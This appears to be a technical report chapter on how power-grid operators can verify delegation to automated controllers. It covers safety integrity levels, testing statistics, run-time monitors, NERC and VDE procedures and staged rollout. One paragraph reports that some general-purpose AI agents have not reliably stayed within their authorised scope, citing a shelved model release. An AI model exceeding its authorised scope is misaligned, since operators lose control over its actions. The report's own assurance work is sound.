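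Evidence is mixed on whether showing operators what the automation is doing helps them. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped with the automation of individual components, but not in an experiment with automation that carried out procedures for the operator. A display design that works for one automatic valve may therefore not work for software that plans a whole sequence of switching.

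Practice is the most direct way to preserve skill. Bainbridge suggests giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or simulator training where that isn't practical. In a control room, operators could plan redispatch by hand on quiet days and compare the result with the software's plan. They couldn't practise a blackout this way, so they would need a simulator for emergencies. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies as well as fixed responses. She notes that it would be ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence.

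A simulator can also include wrong recommendations to test whether operators catch them. Including them on the real grid would be a mistake, because deliberate errors would teach operators to distrust the tool. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, developed a suitable way to measure the results. Their test tool, a neural network, suggests how to deal with the possible loss of a line or generator. The researchers record how long operators take, how many changes they make and how far the simulated grid remains outside its limits. They also use heart-rate measurements and questionnaires to assess workload and trust. So far they have tried the method on one pilot participant, which shows that it can work but not how often grid operators would catch a bad recommendation.

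## How can a level of delegation be verified?

Before delegating control, a system operator needs evidence about both the controller and the people supervising it. Suppose a supplier describes its congestion controller as level 3 on the German scale, limited to 60 megawatts of curtailment, and safe to leave running overnight. The operator needs separate evidence for each claim, showing that the supplier has classified the controller correctly, that the controller stays within its authority, and that it is dependable enough to run overnight.

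The classification is the easiest part to check, although SAE says that driving levels can't be measured because they describe what the manufacturer intended. The German levels for a single function depend on how the function starts and whether it waits for approval, and an engineer can observe both. The engineer traces the path of a command to the equipment, then withholds approval to see whether the equipment moves. A tool sold as decision support would fail this check if it sent its command after the operator had not responded for four minutes. A software update can change the result, so engineers have to repeat the check after each one.

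Whether the controller stays within its authority depends mostly on what checks its orders before they reach the equipment. If only the controller's own program prevents a 90-megawatt cut, engineers have to verify that whole program. If a separate program checks every order, they can concentrate on testing that program with orders it should refuse, such as a cut of 61 megawatts or an order for a wind farm that isn't on the list. This separation is especially important for general-purpose AI agents, some of which have not reliably stayed within their authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had this problem in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

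A controller can pass both checks and still be dangerous. For example, one that never sends an order stays within its authority while the line overheats. Dependability concerns how often the controller will do the wrong thing, or nothing, when it matters. It is by far the hardest of the three claims to verify.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions that use electrical or electronic equipment, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is an action that prevents harm, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. A dangerous failure is one that stops the function from preventing harm.

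| SIL | Needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much harm a failure would do, how often the function has to act, and what else would prevent the harm. For example, a remedial action scheme trips a generator when one of a power station's two lines opens. Suppose a line opens once a year on average while the station is at full output, and the company will accept a serious overload once in 500 years. The scheme may then fail once in every 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. If an independent relay would prevent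 the overload in nine out of ten of those failures, the scheme may fail once in every 50 times, which is SIL 1. The scheme is at level 3 of the German automation scale in both cases.

A function with a low level of automation can need high integrity. For example, software that shows a repair crew whether a line is live doesn't operate anything, so it would be at level 1a. But if it shows a live line as dead, somebody could be killed. In practice crews test and earth the line themselves, and this precaution allows the company to accept a less dependable display. FirstEnergy's alarm software was also at level 1a, and its silent failure contributed to the blackout of 2003. By contrast, a device that switches off one household's water heater when demand is high acts alone, at level 3, but could fail every month without doing much harm.

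A safety integrity level (SIL) means something slightly different for software than for hardware. Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a relay's parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so IEC 61508 specifies development methods for each SIL instead. A software SIL therefore largely reflects how carefully people built the software. The standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 or above.

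Power companies don't generally assign SILs to their protection relays. They rely on duplicate relays, backup relays further away, and regular tests.

### How much can testing show?

Suppose a controller runs for $n$ hours without a dangerous failure. If it fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance would be only 5 per cent:

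$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the controller has fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures an hour, the threshold for SIL 3, engineers would need about $3 \times 10^7$ hours of operation without a dangerous failure. This would take about 3,400 years with one controller, or 34 years with a hundred. A single failure during the test would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of hours tested, and one controller would then need 5,400 years.

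Even these figures are optimistic for a grid, because the calculation makes several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant, although storms and heatwaves make failures more likely.
- Failures are independent, so a hundred controllers count as a hundred separate tests. If they run the same software through the same storm, they are closer to one.
- The test conditions match those in which the controller will work.
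- Somebody notices every dangerous failure.
- The software doesn't change. Strictly, every update restarts the count.

Hours are also a poor unit for testing a controller that is rarely needed. If it has nothing to do for 8,700 hours a year, those hours are hardly evidence of how it handles an overload. A better unit is the number of occasions on which it has to act. By the same rule, no failures on $n$ occasions gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the probability of failure per occasion. The remedial action scheme that may fail once in 500 operations would need about 1,500 successful ones, which would take 1,500 years on the real grid at one operation a year. A simulator could run them in a day or so, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulator resembles the grid.

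Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that when a program has run for ten years without a failure, someone who knows nothing else about it can expect only about an even chance of another ten years without one.

Testing can still establish more modest claims. Showing that a failure rate is below $10^{-5}$ an hour, enough for SIL 1, takes about 300,000 hours of testing, which 34 controllers could accumulate in a year if the assumptions held. Tests also find faults that engineers can fix, which is probably their main value. But a claim of very high dependability needs other kinds of evidence too.

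### What can supplement testing?

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be checked against evidence. For example, the claim that a power line won't stay overloaded for more than 15 minutes might depend on correct measurements, a controller that responds within a minute, wind farms that follow its commands, and a backup for when they don't. A reviewer can then see which of these claims lack evidence.

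A safety case can be unreliable because its writers may already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

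*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) labels important claims as guaranteed by the design, argued, targeted or measured, and safety cases could do the same. The book is an unreviewed proposal for company IT systems, and the labels let readers see immediately that it presents none of its own figures as measured.

Simulation can concentrate on rare events. Suppose two particular lines fail together in one hour out of 100,000. An engineer who simulated ordinary hours would wait a long time to see this happen. Instead, the engineer simulates 1,000 hours that all include the double failure and finds that the controller fails dangerously in 20 of them. The estimated rate from this cause is

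$$\frac{20}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

This takes 1,000 simulated hours instead of about 100 million. But if the lines fail together ten times as often as assumed, perhaps because they share a row of towers, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The simulator also has to include the causes of failure. A model of the Spanish grid in which every relay had its required setting would not have shown the plants that disconnected too early in 2025. Engineers can only simulate the rare events they think of, so this method is better for measuring known dangers than for finding new ones.

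Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range. Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik*, a study for VDE, contrast it with the usual practice of testing a neural network on sample data. As a very small example, suppose a learned controller orders a cut, in megawatts, of

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1.3\,(F - 100)\bigr) + \max\bigl(0,\ 0.4\,(v - 10)\bigr)$$

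where $F$ is the flow on a line in megawatts and $v$ is the wind speed in metres per second. If the flow is at most 120 and the wind speed at most 25, the first term can't exceed 26 and the other can't exceed 6. The order therefore can't exceed 32 megawatts, and no amount of testing could establish this as firmly.

A real network has thousands of such terms feeding into one another. Simple bounds like these soon become too loose to be useful, and exact methods can take impractically long. The proof also covers only the property someone chose to prove. It doesn't show that 32 megawatts is enough, or that the measured flow is correct. To prove that the overload will clear, engineers have to include a model of the grid in the proof, so an error in the model can invalidate the conclusion.

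Run-time assurance reduces how much engineers have to prove about a complicated controller. A simple monitor checks the controller's actions and switches to a trusted fallback if an action breaches a limit. Most of the safety argument then rests on the monitor and the fallback, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. The idea is well established in aviation and is attractive for uncrewed aircraft whose main software is too complex to certify.

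The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. In the wind-farm example, the line can carry its overload for 15 minutes and the largest permitted cut takes six. If detecting the problem and switching take another minute, the monitor has to start no later than eight minutes into the overload, even if the controller seems about to fix it. Without this deadline, the monitor would catch excessive orders but miss a controller's failure to act.

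Run-time assurance is probably the most useful of these methods for a grid controller with a narrow task, but it's harder to apply to a grid than to a drone that can land. The fallback has to be safe whenever the monitor might use it. Cutting all three wind farms relieves an overloaded line but does harm if the grid is short of power. The monitor can react only to what it measures. During the Iberian blackout, a monitor that checked only for low frequency would have reacted after most of the damage was done.

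In aviation, developers of conventional flight software trace each piece of code to a requirement. They can't do this for a neural network, because no single number inside it implements a requirement. EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", which takes much of the evidence from the data and the training. The applicant defines the operating domain, shows that the data cover it, keeps test data separate from training data, and estimates how well the model's performance will carry over to new inputs. The applicant then checks the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft.

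Learning assurance would reveal that a grid controller had learned from ten years of records without an ice storm, but it wouldn't supply the missing data or produce a failure rate. EASA decided to refuse machine learning at first in the two most critical classes of aircraft software and hardware, which suggests that the agency doesn't consider learning assurance sufficient for very high dependability.

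### How North America checks remedial action schemes

Grid operators already have a procedure for approving one kind of delegated control, set out in the reliability standard PRC-012-2 in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). US regulators approved the standard in 2017, and NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* set a three-year wait before it took effect.

| When | What has to happen |
|---|---|
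| Before a new or modified scheme enters service | The owner describes it to the reliability coordinator, which reviews it within four months, and fixes any problem the coordinator finds |
| At least every five years | Planners check that the scheme still works and doesn't interfere with other schemes or protection |
| Within 120 days of an operation, or of a failure to operate | The owner helps to analyse whether the scheme should have acted, did as designed, solved the problem and caused any other |
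| Within six months of learning of a deficiency | The owner helps to draw up a plan to correct it |
| At least every six years, or 12 for a scheme with limited impact | The owner helps to test the whole scheme |

The reliability coordinator is the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), an early draft, explains that having the coordinator review a scheme reduces conflicts of interest, because the scheme's owner and the planners may do business with one another. This is a clear improvement on the driving levels, which the manufacturer assigns to its own product.

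NERC uses a rule similar to N-1 security for dependability, instead of a probability. If one component malfunctions and sets off the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, without cascading failures, overloaded equipment or voltages outside their limits. If one component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standard requires. Schemes with limited impact are exempt from both requirements, but planners must confirm that neither a mistaken operation nor a failure to operate could start a cascade or a voltage collapse.

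The test interval sets a rough limit on dependability. Suppose a scheme depends on a part that fails silently once in 100 years on average. With a test every six years, a failure stays hidden for three years on average, so the chance that the scheme is out of action when needed is about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{0.01 \times 6}{2} = 3 \text{ per cent}$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate per year and $T$ is the years between tests. That is in the range of SIL 1. With two such parts, either of which is enough, the chance falls to $(\lambda T)^2/3$, or about 0.12 per cent, which is in the range of SIL 2. This is why the single-failure rule achieves more than the tests alone, provided that nothing disables both parts at once. Many modern devices also check themselves continuously, so a real scheme may do better.

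The procedure would be awkward for a controller that learns. NERC counts any change to a scheme's logic, other than the correction of an existing error, as a modification that needs a new review. A controller that retrained itself every night would presumably need a new review every day, and each review can take four months. The single-failure rule is about components, so an owner could follow it and still have no protection against a learned controller that works as designed but chooses the wrong generator, because a second identical copy would make the same mistake.

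The standard requires a grid that can survive the scheme being wrong in one way at a time, and an investigation after each operation. It doesn't require proof that the scheme is rarely wrong, which makes it a sensible starting point for a controller whose failure rate nobody can measure.

### What evidence do regulators want for AI?

Regulators have said much less about AI in control rooms. *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, lists possible evidence such as stress tests, independent audits and monitoring in service. It also reports that the industry lacks a shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient and has few ways to monitor AI in real time. Ofgem wants assurance to cover the behaviour of the whole system as well as the model, which is right for a grid. However, the document adds no requirements. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the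 energy sector* proposes guidance on good practice.

As of August 2026, no US state utility commission had addressed utilities' operational use of AI, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Arizona's commission had opened an inquiry and expected to hold a workshop in October. Existing rules still apply, and Mondaq notes that a company that updates its models often may struggle to meet NERC's cybersecurity requirements for managing changes. New York regulators warned in September that the growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026).

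The power industry is also developing its own methods. In August, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) announced SAFERai.power, an initiative that will produce a framework covering failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for evidence from suppliers and utilities, and an open-source assessment tool. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and suppliers such as Microsoft and NVIDIA among the founding members. Broad membership should help the templates become widely used, though some members will be judging products that other members sell.

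Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) addresses whether a utility is ready for a particular use of AI, starting from the consequences of failure. It attributes most failed AI projects to a mismatch between what a business needs and what its organisation can do, so a good controller may still be a bad choice for a company without the staff to supervise it.

### VDE's process for AI in grid control

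Stiasny and colleagues give the most detailed account of VDE's four-step process for introducing AI. The steps are a requirement profile, development, a check against the profile, and monitored operation. Most of the difficulty is in the first step.

A requirement profile has to be specific enough to check, and "the forecast must be accurate" is too vague. The profile has to include the measure of accuracy, the data and physical models for the check, and the operating domain, including whether its edges are part of it. It also has to account for how likely errors are and what they would cause, so the tool's future users have to help write the profile.

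Developers may then use almost any method, including one without AI. Stiasny and colleagues illustrate this with software that chooses settings for protection relays. It searches partly at random and can suggest different settings each time. Engineers can still check the settings, without knowing how the software found them, by simulating faults across the whole network and seeing whether the right relays trip. The check is only as reliable as the network model and the choice of faults, but experts can approve both before anybody builds the AI.

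If the model passes, the developers freeze its parameters, so it stops learning. During operation, staff record unexpected behaviour and check whether the requirements still fit the grid. If they don't, the company has to decide whether to keep using the model, and needs a fallback ready in case it stops. Stiasny and colleagues point out that a repair has to change the requirements as well as correct the model for the one case that went wrong, because the old check let the error through.

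For a first project, they recommend a use in which mistakes are easy to detect or fairly harmless. For example, they compare a power cut in a small part of a low-voltage network to an excavator hitting a cable, provided that the company can restore supply within a limited time. An existing conventional method is also useful as a benchmark. They prefer AI that advises or optimises to AI that operates in closed loop, and want qualified staff to keep the final decision.

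The process establishes whether a tool meets its requirements, but it doesn't include steps for giving the tool more authority later. A system operator that wants to move from using the tool for advice to closed-loop control has to add those steps.

### From replay to closed loop

One way to verify a level of delegation is to release the controller in stages, each testing something new before more depends on the controller. The table applies this to the wind-farm controller. Its numbers are invented, and a real company would derive its own from the harm a failure could cause.

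| Stage | What the controller does | Promote when | Demote when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Runs on recorded and simulated overloads | It makes no dangerous order in 3,000 overloads that its developers have never used | Not applicable |
| Shadow running | Receives live data, but its orders go only to a log | Engineers can explain every disagreement with the operators over a full year | It makes an order outside its authority |
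| Advice | Shows its proposals to operators | Operators have checked 200 proposals and found none of the last 100 unsafe | An operator finds an unsafe proposal |
| Limited closed loop | Makes cuts of up to 20 megawatts while an operator is ready to take over | It clears 30 real overloads in time | An overload lasts more than eight minutes |
| Full delegation | Makes cuts of up to 60 megawatts | Not applicable | As above, or the network changes beyond what engineers have studied |

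Replaying recorded overloads takes little effort, and 3,000 without a dangerous order would put the upper bound on the rate of such orders at about 1 in 1,000, if the recordings represent the overloads the controller would face in use. But a recording doesn't change in response to the controller's orders. If an operator cut 20 megawatts at 14:05, the recorded flow at 14:10 reflects that cut, whatever the controller would have done. Engineers need a simulator to calculate how the flow would have changed under the controller's orders. They also need to keep the test cases from the developers, because if a team tries 20 versions on the same cases and keeps the one that passes, it may have passed partly by luck.

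Shadow running exposes the controller to late measurements, broken sensors and maintenance work, which recordings often leave out. A year of it is good evidence that the data connections work, but weak evidence that the controller does, because overloads may be too rare to test it quickly. If the area has one overload a month, a controller that fails on 22 per cent of overloads would still have a 5 per cent chance of handling all 12 correctly.

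The advice stage adds the operators' knowledge, such as a repair crew's plans. Their approval is useful evidence only if they check each proposal, so the company should limit the number of proposals and ask for a reason as well as a yes or no. Some functions have to skip this stage because nobody can approve an action that has to happen within a tenth of a second. Engineers test a relay, for example, by feeding it simulated currents and voltages instead.

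In closed loop, the wind farms receive the controller's orders directly for the first time. Starting with 20 megawatts limits the harm if the farms don't respond as expected, but it doesn't test a 60-megawatt cut, which might move the flow onto a different line. The last promotion therefore still depends on simulation, and the monitor and fallback should be in place well before it.

The process of raising an automated controller's level of delegation can take weeks, and a named person should sign the decision. Lowering the level should be automatic where possible, so that the controller can't send another order while people argue about whether the last one was unsafe. The company also has to set the criteria before the trial starts, or the people who have spent two years on the project will find reasons to excuse a failure.

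After a software change, the controller should return to the replay stage, consistent with NERC's reviews and VDE's frozen parameters. Repeating every stage for a small correction would discourage engineers from making it, so a reasonable compromise is to run the new version in shadow mode while the old one stays in control, and compare their commands.

To demote a controller safely, a system operator also needs enough staff trained for the level below the one it is using. When a controller drops from closed loop to advice at night, whoever is on shift has to take over its work. If that person last planned a cut by hand two years ago, the lower level may be the more dangerous one.
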